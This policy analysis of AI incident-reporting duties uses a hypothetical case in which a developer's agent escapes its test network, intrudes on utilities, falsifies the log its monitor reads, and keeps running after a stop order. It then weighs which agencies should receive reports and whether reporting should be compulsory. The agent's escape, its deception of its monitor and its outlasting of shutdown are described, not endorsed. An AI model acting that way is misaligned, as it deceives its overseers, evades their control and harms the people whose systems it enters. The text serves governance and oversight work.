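| California SB 53, 15-day report | Alder | Finds the intrusion, Mon Feb 1, or false log entries, Thu Feb 4 | Tue Feb 16 or Fri Feb 19 | Uncertain |
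| New York RAISE Act | Alder | Finds false log entries, Thu Feb 4, 16:00 | Sun Feb 7, 16:00 | Uncertain |
| Illinois SB 315 | Alder | See the act | See the act | Uncertain |

Several duties don't apply. No company involved has listed shares, so nobody has to file with the SEC. The agent reached no government information, which rules out the federal contract clauses, and nothing happened in the UK or Australia. Voluntary reports to CAISI and NSA have no deadline.

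Tarrow has to check on the day whether the CIRCIA rule, which lawyers expected in early 2027, has taken effect. If it hasn't, Tarrow can still report to CISA voluntarily.

On Thursday, Alder's engineers discover that the agent had written false entries in the log its monitor reads. This could meet SB 53's deception test, though Alder would still have to judge whether it showed a materially increased catastrophic risk. Without the false entries, California's 15-day rule would probably not apply, because state officials put even the Hugging Face attack below the reporting threshold and Alder's incident did less damage.

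New York's law is harder to apply in time. METR describes the RAISE Act as quite similar to California's law, apart from faster reporting and more detailed safety frameworks, so Alder assumes that the definitions match. Alder counts the reporting deadline from Thursday afternoon, when it first has evidence of deception. If the deadline runs from Monday's discovery instead, the report was due at 09:00 on Thursday, seven hours before anybody saw the false entries.

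### Days two to fifteen

Weidental sends its early warning on Tuesday morning and names Alder as the source. Tarrow starts replacing the stolen password, which it also uses at ten other utilities, and keeps all 11 links off until it finishes on Friday. Such delays are realistic. Help Net Security reported that CISA took longer than expected to replace its own leaked keys in 2026 because its systems connect with those of federal and industry partners.

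On Wednesday, Weidental finds that the agent read the names and email addresses of 1,900 customers. Alder determines that the agent left the test network by passing traffic through the software-update site. Its analysts are also using another company's model to help read the agent's transcripts, on a machine with no network connection. According to National Law Review, the Key Practices warn developers to treat an agent's output as possibly containing exploits aimed at the monitor, and a model that reads transcripts faces the same risk.

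The false log entries on Thursday explain why Alder had the wrong login time. They also cast doubt on other facts that Alder had marked "confirmed" based on the same log. Alder changes these to "likely" and asks Tarrow and Weidental to check them against their own records.

On Friday, February 5, Alder reports to the EU's AI Office and to New York. It also files with Cal OES in California, 11 days before the earlier of the two possible deadlines. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the copy of the law in AGORA, an online library of AI laws, requires only four things in the report: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Alder can amend the report later. Cal OES may pass the report to the federal government, so Alder makes sure it matches what CISA has received.

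Weidental tells the data protection authority the same day and emails the affected customers. Alder sends CAISSI and NSA the transcripts and its best explanation of the agent's actions, with Weidental's customer data removed.

Alder publishes a statement on Monday, February 8, leaving out Tarrow's name at Tarrow's request. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. Alder therefore writes that it doesn't know why the agent falsified the log. Until it knows, calling the risk minimal would be hard to defend.

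Over the next four days Alder rebuilds the test network and reruns the original task 200 times in an isolated copy. The agent escapes in three runs but never falsifies the log. Alder then replays the original incident, and the new controls block it. Alder also uses other agents to look for weaknesses in the controls. The Vanguard USA quotes the agencies' advice to do this only where out-of-scope actions couldn't harm critical systems, so Alder physically disconnects the copy from the internet first.

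On Friday, February 12, Alder sends its results to Tarrow, Linden, Weidental and CAISSI and proposes to restart the evaluation on Tuesday. Linden objects that nobody has tested the shutdown with agents on separate cloud accounts, which is where it failed on February 1. Alder runs this test on Monday, February 15. Two of the 40 agents are still running after five minutes, the limit Alder had set, so its leaders keep the evaluation paused. After fifteen days they still don't know why the agent falsified the log or what the two deleted environments contained.

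### If attribution comes six days late

Suppose instead that Alder's on-call staff mistake the February 1 alert for a normal part of the test, much as OpenAI's did on June 27, 2026. The agents keep running. Alder doesn't link its model to the intrusions until 09:00 on Sunday, February 7, and finds the false log entries the following Wednesday. Tarrow and Weidental each notice the intrusions at the same times as before, but don't know who is responsible.

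| Duty | Original deadline | With late attribution |
|---|---|---|
| NIS2 early warning and notification | Feb 2 and 4, 12:00 | Unchanged |
| EU data protection law | Feb 6, 14:00 | Unchanged |
| CIRCIA, if in effect | Feb 4, 15:00 | Unchanged |
| EU AI Act, five-day rule | Feb 6 | Feb 12 |
| New York RAISE Act | Feb 7, 16:00 | Feb 13, 16:00 |
| California SB 53, 15-day report | Feb 16 or 19 | Feb 22 or 25 |

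The victims' deadlines do not change, because they depend on the intrusion, regardless of who caused it. Mondaq's *What CIRCIA Means For The Nation's Critical Infrastructure* explains that the 72 hours begin with a reasonable belief based on facts, before the forensic investigation is complete. Its example is a water utility whose operator sees a control system communicating with the outside world and can't tell whether the cause is an attack or a misconfigured device. Tarrow would report an unknown intruder by Thursday and add Alder's name after learning it.

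This depends on the victims noticing the intrusion. In the original version, they learned of it from Alder. If they had missed it, as Services Australia did in the Medicare case, their deadlines would move too, and Tarrow might have deleted some of its logs by then.

Alder's own deadlines move by six days only if regulators accept that it learned nothing relevant on February 1. They might argue that the alert gave Alder reason to suspect its model. Alder can avoid that dispute in California by filing no later than February 16, nine days after attribution, but in the EU the original deadline has already passed.

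### If a contractor's employee is injured

In the second variation, Alder makes the connection on February 1 as before, but the agent has left a timed command in one of Linden's pumps. At 15:00 UTC on Tuesday, February 2, the pump starts and crushes a Tarrow technician's hand. He enters hospital at 16:00, and Tarrow, which learns of this immediately, tells Alder at 17:00. The existing duties remain, and the injury adds or strengthens these:

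- Tarrow must report the hospital admission to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration by 16:00 on Wednesday, February 3, because federal workplace safety rules give employers 24 hours.
- Alder must report to Cal OES by February 17. Loss of control of a frontier model that causes bodily injury is a critical safety incident even without deception.
- If other pumps may contain similar commands, Alder must also alert a suitable authority by 17:00 on February 3. SB 53 refers to agencies "with jurisdiction", so for a danger in Ohio that probably means an Ohio agency.
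- New York's 72 hours would end at 17:00 on Friday, February 5, if its definition matches California's.
- Under the EU's code, serious harm to health has a 15-day deadline, February 17. It is unclear whether an injury in Ohio counts, and Alder's five-day report is due sooner anyway.

The injury could also make it easier to show that the incident was "substantial" under CIRCIA, but Tarrow's deadline would stay the same.

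The cause of the injury matters. If the technician had instead slipped while running a pump that had to be worked by hand because Linden had disconnected the remote link as a precaution, Alder could argue that the precaution, rather than the loss of control, caused the injury. The state could reply that the precaution was needed only because of the agent. The act doesn't say how direct the cause must be, so Alder would do better to report.

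### Judging the response afterwards

A reviewer can assess the original version of the incident with six measures:

| Measure | Alder's result |
|---|---|
| Time from detection to first notice | 26 minutes |
| Time to reach every affected party | 100 minutes for Tarrow, Linden and Weidental; four days for Weidental's customers |
| Agents still running after the stop order | 3 of 39, for 21, 38 and 71 minutes |
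| Evidence lost | 2 of 40 test environments |
| Corrections issued | 2 |
| Restart conditions met | No, and Alder didn't restart |

The first measure relies on Alder's own account of when it detected the agent. Weidental's logs show that the agent entered at 03:20, so a reviewer can also count from that time, which gives 6 hours and 6 minutes.

An organisation counts as reached only when somebody there responds, because a warning can go unanswered, as the ones about CISA's leaked keys did. The four days given for reaching Weidental's customers is therefore a minimum, because Weidental knows only when it sent the emails.

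The third measure can make a slow developer look faster than it was, because the count begins with the stop order. In the late-attribution version, nobody gives that order for six days, and the count leaves those days out. The reviewer should also record how long agents ran after the first alert.

A company can avoid corrections by saying nothing until it is certain, so having none isn't necessarily a good sign. Asking how long each mistake went uncorrected and whether anyone acted on it is more useful. Alder's wrong login time went uncorrected for 11 hours. If Tarrow had searched its records only from 06:45 onwards, it would have missed the agent's first 47 minutes.

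## Who should receive reports, and whether reporting should be compulsory

In the first week of a hypothetical incident, Alder AI reported to CISA, CAISSI, NSA, two American states and the EU's AI Office. Nobody had planned the whole list; each law or guidance document had added its own recipient.

In late 2026, the US government was still deciding who should receive AI incident reports and whether to require them. CISA's compulsory reporting rule for critical infrastructure was under White House review on November 11, and a new White House task force was examining how companies report AI incidents.

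### What a report is for

Healey (2026) argues in *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* that governments will never harmonise their reporting rules until they know what they need the information for. He wants each report to serve a stated public purpose. Officials should first say which decisions they will base on the information. Those decisions determine how soon the report has to arrive and which questions the form should include.

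A 2023 federal government report found that 22 agencies had reporting requirements, using 13 forms and 10 websites, and that only three agencies accepted another agency's form. CSIS's *Are Cyber Incident Reporting Rules Working?* cites 52 separate requirements from the same report.

Healey writes about cyber incidents in general. For a control incident, his test might produce something like this:

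| Purpose | Decision | Useful deadline | Facts needed | Natural recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limit the damage | Whom to warn and what to disconnect | An hour or so | Accounts and addresses used; whether the agent is still running | CISA |
| Understand the model | Which tests and safeguards to change | Weeks | Transcripts, model checkpoint, training details | CAISSI |
| Enforce the law | Whether to investigate | Days, so that evidence survives | Who approved what, and what they knew | FBI, regulators, state attorneys general |
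| Avoid a diplomatic crisis | Whether to call another government | Hours | Country affected; evidence that nobody ordered the action | White House |
| Improve the rules | Whether to change the law | Every few months | Comparable counts, including near-misses | A body that publishes its findings |

California's 15-day deadline is much too long for warning a victim, and it may not leave enough time to explain why a model misbehaved.

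Healey's test is more useful as a reason to refuse a new reporting duty when another agency already collects the same facts than as a literal rule. Applied literally, it could produce even more forms, because every agency can think of a purpose.

### CISA's advantages and its lost staff

CISA already has a reporting portal and contacts among infrastructure operators, so it is the obvious choice to receive reports when the aim is to limit damage. In May 2026 its former director Jen Easterly called for it to have the power to work with frontier AI developers, cloud providers and operators to fix the most serious vulnerabilities, according to Axios' *Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack* (2026). Small organisations have the most to gain from CISA's help, and Representative James Walkinshaw, a Democrat, pointed out that many local governments and infrastructure operators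 can't defend themselves against a foreign state without it.

But CISA has become weaker. MeriTalk's *Bacon, Walkinshaw Push Congress to Strengthen CISA Amid Rising AI Cyber Threats* reported in May that the agency had roughly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025, and that the Trump administration had proposed cutting its budget by hundreds of millions of dollars. Members of both parties have criticised this, including Don Bacon, the Republican chairman of a House cyber subcommittee, who said the administration had weakened CISA because it didn't realise how much the agency contributed to defence.

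The losses affect the contacts that make CISA attractive. Federal News Network's *CISA cyber partnerships face ‘standstill’ amid cuts* (2026) reported in April that departures, especially from the Stakeholder Engagement Division, had badly damaged CISA's ability to coordinate with companies. Michael Daniel, who coordinated cyber policy in the Obama White House, told Axios that CISA lacked "the bench strength" to advise policymakers on how the threat was changing.

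CISA's leadership was also temporary. Nick Andersen was acting director in June, and Chris Butera was acting head of its cybersecurity work in November. These reports don't show how many of the remaining staff handle incidents, and Congress can reject proposed budget cuts. Still, the reports suggest that a developer should test its CISA contacts before relying on them.

CISA still has some role in the administration's AI work. After the executive order of June 2, Andersen said CISA would have a part in securing advanced models, using AI for defence and helping organisations manage the risks of adopting it. MeriTalk's *CISA Prepares Wave of AI Initiatives Following New Executive Order* reports that he gave work with frontier developers as an example.

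### CAISSI and NSA

CAISI's staff test frontier models, so they can probably learn more from an agent's transcript than CISA's responders can. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 CNAS report by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends that the government make CAISI its lead agency for AI risks and fund it accordingly.

By June 2026 the centre had agreements with Microsoft, Google DeepMind, xAI, OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a commentator's newsletter, *The Mythos Boomerang*. The newsletter said Congress had earmarked $10 million for the centre's expansion and concluded that money was no longer a serious problem. That seems optimistic, since OpenAI would spend as much in under 20 days on the search of its old records.

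The NSA can add intelligence that neither CAISI nor the developer has, such as evidence that a foreign state planted the command an agent followed. It can also examine classified material. But an affected party needs to know quickly which account to close, and a warning based on classified intelligence may need review first. A developer with many foreign customers might also hesitate to send records of their conversations to an intelligence agency.

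CAISI and NSA are therefore well suited to finding out why a model misbehaved, but neither has CISA's network of contacts for warning a water utility outside working hours.

### The White House task force

President Trump announced the leaders of his "Super Intelligence Force" on October 4. They are Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. According to CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026), the group reports to Trump and his chief of staff and coordinates the government's dealings with AI companies, infrastructure providers and the public.

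The best argument for sending reports to the task force is that its leaders control very different resources and have direct access to the president. If CISA and the FBI disagreed about whether to keep an intruder's access open, the task force might settle it in an hour. It could also decide whether to contact a foreign government.

Ferguson's role is a problem for developers, however. The FTC was already investigating several of them when he joined the task force, so a developer that reported to the task force would be informing the head of an agency that might take it to court. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* describes the task force as a group of advisers. Such a group would need its own duty officers before it could take emergency calls.

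None of the four leaders comes from CISA or its parent department. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported on October 5 that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. Four weeks later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' warnings that, without CISA, the group could stumble in its work with infrastructure operators. Geller describes only CISA's absence from public discussions, so its staff may still be helping privately.

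The task force may choose who receives incident reports rather than receive them itself. It has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI, so its report would be due on February 1, 2027 if the period began with Trump's announcement. According to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), which cites Reuters, the task force will examine existing ways of reporting AI incidents and how the government could respond better under its existing powers. A general duty for developers to report would need a new law, so that part of the review may not cover it.

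On November 12, Michael told the group about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share cybersecurity information. The administration's statement, as CNA reported it, leaves open whether developers would have to follow the standards.

### An independent investigator

OpenAI chose which dates METR and Redwood Research would examine in the review of the Hugging Face attack. An independent investigator with the power to demand evidence could have asked about the warning on June 27 and the decision to resume testing on July 7.

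The usual American model is the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents and publishes its findings but can't fine anyone. Plaintiffs can't use its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Adam Shostack and Adrian Sanabria argued at a 2026 security conference that every industry concerned with safety except cybersecurity publishes the details of its failures. Their talk appears in Shostack + Associates' *Lesson-learning workstream*.

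The United States has tried a weaker version, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which couldn't force anyone to give evidence. The Department of Homeland Security set it up in 2022 to study major incidents and dismissed its members in January 2025. In a draft essay, Shostack and Tarah Wheeler argued that the board's use of classified input had needlessly damaged its credibility, because outsiders can't check secret evidence. An AI investigator that relied heavily on the NSA would face the same objection.

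An investigator would be no help during an emergency, and a thorough investigation can take a year or more. Egan and colleagues recommended both better emergency response and a way to review incidents afterwards. The investigator could therefore receive its evidence from CISA and CAISSI once the danger was over, and a developer wouldn't need to contact it on the first day.

### One entry point or several

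Under the plan in SC Media's opinion article on CIRCIA, a company would send one complete report to CISA, which would pass it to the other agencies. The original report's legal protections would apply to every copy, and the company wouldn't face extra liability because of how the government shared it. Other agencies could still ask their own questions. According to the article, CIRCIA already provides some of this by requiring agencies that receive reports of covered incidents to share them with CISA.

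Companies have good reason to want a simpler system. Representatives of three critical infrastructure sectors told GAO that conflicting and redundant cybersecurity rules made their jobs much harder (Geller, *GAO report spotlights industry’s concerns about overlapping cybersecurity regulations*, 2026). Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026) reported on September 29 that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross had promised a CIRCIA rule that fits existing requirements. Companies can't check whether it does until the government publishes the rule.

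Having a single address for reports wouldn't remove most of the burden. Alder could call both CISA and CAISSI in a few minutes, but its lawyers needed days to work out which laws applied. Skadden's *Federal Report Proposes Harmonization of Divergent Cyber Incident Reporting Regimes* (2023) explains that federal agencies define a reportable incident differently, with terms such as "serious impact", "substantial loss" or "disruption". For some agencies, a possible adverse effect is enough. Unless the definitions match, the company still has to check the incident against each one before filling in the shared form.

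Specialised channels can also do work that a general reporting desk can't. At Gold Eagle, the federal clearinghouse for software flaws, engineers from industry and government confirm reported flaws, decide which are most urgent and fix them. One of its aims is to stop companies from duplicating each other's work on the same flaw, according to *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026). Sending every flaw through an incident desk first would delay this work.

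A single entry point can also fail completely. In May 2026, CISA did not answer any of nine emails about its own leaked keys. If CISA were the only recipient, a developer whose first message went unread would have no other official channel. It would be safer for CISA to answer emergency calls at all hours and forward the AI evidence to CAISSI the same day, while developers could still contact CAISSI directly.

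The CNAS proposals also divide the work. Egan and colleagues would put CAISSI in charge of AI risks, but they want AI companies to help update CISA's response playbooks. They also want AI companies to be represented in the planned AI-ISAC, and they want regular exercises that include non-profit organisations.

### The case for keeping reports voluntary

Supporters of voluntary reporting say it leads companies to share information sooner and more frankly. A company that can call for help without triggering a legal process has less reason to consult its lawyers first. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues that institutions usually disclose less when the law forces them to share, especially if they could be sued over what they disclose.

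*Cyber Proposals Should Reject Impractical Obligations and Victim Shaming*, an article from the law firm Wiley, argues that a 24-hour deadline is too short to establish the facts reliably in many incidents. It also argues that compulsory reporting would do little to reduce attacks while putting extra work on victims. The software industry association BSA accepts that some reporting duties are justified, but its *10 Principles for Cyber Incident Reporting Harmonization Around the Globe* (2025) would limit them to incidents of national or international significance.

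Definitions are also a problem for AI. The agencies published their definition of a control incident only in October 2026. If Congress wrote it into law now, companies might spend years reporting the wrong events. Congress could let an agency update the definition, but CISA's long delay over the CIRCIA rule shows how slow agency rulemaking can be.

The administration has preferred voluntary commitments. In late September, leading AI companies signed the White House Accord, agreeing to internal controls, external audits and regular discussions on safety standards, according to Outlook India's *Trump Names Jay Clayton To Lead New ‘Super Intelligence Force’ On AI*. Trump said the companies "understand that they have to self-police", CNN reported. None of these commitments obliges companies to report incidents to the government, although an auditor might find incidents that a company had not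 disclosed.

Much of the case for voluntary reporting concerns victims of crime. It seems unfair to make a hospital fill in forms while criminals are encrypting its records. That argument is weaker for a source developer, which caused the incident and may be the only party that knows about it.

### The case for compulsory reporting

The main evidence for compulsory reporting comes from the events of 2026. CNA notes that developers often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. The companies at fault decided what to tell outsiders and when. OpenAI held back its Medicare notice for at least 29 days, and Google saw no need to announce Gemini's three break-ins.

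A duty to report takes part of that decision away from the company and gives staff who want to report a stronger argument against others who want to wait. Egan and colleagues propose that Congress protect AI whistleblowers, which would further strengthen the position of those staff.

Support for compulsory cyber reporting crosses party lines. *Time for a National Cyber Incident Disclosure Requirement* (Ellis, 2021), published by the conservative Heritage Foundation, proposes a single requirement to report breaches to the federal government, with incentives to do so while the government can still help. *Breaking the Silence in Cyberspace* (P’ng, 2025) argues that even CIRCIA won't give the government everything it needs to respond to cyber threats, and calls for a comprehensive mandate.

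In *With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, Thallam (2026) suggests an answer to the problem of immature definitions. He attributes the recent failures at OpenAI and Anthropic to faulty test environments, which years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented. He thinks Congress could plausibly create a reporting system without first settling how dangerous the newest models are. A law could, for example, require a report whenever an agent under test enters an outsider's system without permission. This rule would be easy to apply but would miss incidents inside the laboratory.

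Egan and colleagues expected voluntary sharing to become less adequate as transparency became more expensive for companies. So they advised the White House science office to work with CAISSI and others on a plan for compulsory information sharing and testing, in case voluntary methods failed. The 2026 delays are a strong reason to have that plan ready, but whether they justify using it depends partly on facts that nobody has measured well.

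### How many incidents go unreported

Two surveys of cybersecurity staff suggest that many incidents stay secret. Bitdefender, a security company, surveyed 1,200 professionals, and 55.2% said someone had told them to keep a breach confidential. VikingCloud, another security company, surveyed 200 and found that 47% of incidents went unreported because people feared for their reputations or careers. IT Brew's *How to conduct a postmortem that makes a company better* describes both surveys.

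These numbers don't measure how often companies fail to tell the government. An employee may have to keep quiet about a breach that the company has already reported. The fears in VikingCloud's survey are personal, so some respondents may have hidden incidents from their own managers, and a legal duty on the company wouldn't help if the company didn't know. Both firms sell security services, and neither survey measures control incidents.

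The best public clue to how many incidents AI developers leave unreported is California's allegation that OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 incidents of lost control to investigators but made only 27 public. Auditors could produce better evidence by searching a sample of each developer's logs and publishing how many incidents they found and how many of those the developer had reported. The Accord's external audits could include this check without a new law.

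### What agencies do with reports

Companies might report more if they knew what happened to their information. Brett Leatherman, the head of the FBI's cyber division, said in September that industry misunderstood this. He urged companies to "share until it hurts" and said the FBI uses the data to help victims and support investigations (Starks, 2026, *FBI cyber chief worries private sector not sharing enough cyber threat information*). That should reassure a company attacked by a foreign state, but a developer whose AI agent carried out an attack may be the subject of the investigation.

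CSIS asked over a dozen security professionals whether reports had led a government agency to act. Interviews with so few people can provide examples but can't show how often agencies act on reports. CISA could help answer that by publishing how many reports it receives, how quickly it replies and how many warnings result. If most reports led to nothing, the argument about the burden of reporting would be much stronger.

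### Whether compulsion makes reports less frank

Breach notices to consumers, which all 50 states require, offer some evidence of how candid organisations are when reporting is compulsory. In 2020 nearly every notice explained the cause of the breach, but in 2025 seven in ten did not, according to the Identity Theft Resource Center, a non-profit that tracks them. Its president, James Lee, said in IT Brew's *ITRC breach report reveals lack of detailed breach reporting* (2026) that lawyers were advising companies to leave out details the law didn't require, because plaintiffs could use them.

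Compulsion alone can't explain this change, which at first seems to support the Chamber, because the notices were compulsory in both years. Lee blames lawsuits and laws that require too little detail, and his organisation wants lawmakers to make companies state the exact cause. Companies may also be franker in a confidential report to an agency than in a public notice. In 2023 officials asked Congress to exempt both compulsory and voluntary cyber reports from public-records requests, arguing that companies would otherwise be reluctant to report embarrassing breaches (Insurance Journal, 2023).

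### Pending legislation

Representatives Troy Carter and Bennie Thompson, both Democrats, reintroduced the CISA Securing AI Task Force Act on October 8, 2026. The bill would give CISA a year to set up its own task force, which would review AI security work across the agency, identify shortages of skilled staff and advise organisations that use AI. The task force would also brief Congress twice a year, according to MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force*.

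The bill could give developers a clearer contact at CISA, but it wouldn't require them to report anything or, by itself, replace the staff CISA has lost. It will expire when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless both chambers pass it first. The Schiff-Banks bill would make it easier for developers to share information with each other, but sharing would also be voluntary.

### Reporting across borders

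International rules add to the burden. Healey mentions India, which requires notice of some cyber incidents within six hours. Egan and colleagues want the United States to align its approach with its allies' approaches, and to discuss how to respond to incidents in real time with other countries, including adversaries.

Axios reported that the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents on September 25, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, and that the two governments planned another exchange by November. The channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American developer's agent broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might suspect an American intelligence operation. American officials could call promptly to tell them that nobody had ordered the break-in and whom to contact about stopping it.

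American officials can call Chinese officials about an AI incident only if the developer has reported it to the US government. Chinese officials would also have to believe the information, which might be harder if it came through the NSA. Both governments may want to limit what they share, since a full technical account could reveal weaknesses in a power network or an AI laboratory.

Allies could exchange much more. If OpenAI had told CISA about the Medicare breach in August, when it documented the breach, CISA could have called its Australian counterpart directly. The agencies would need to agree in advance which incidents to pass on and whether the developer must also contact the affected party.
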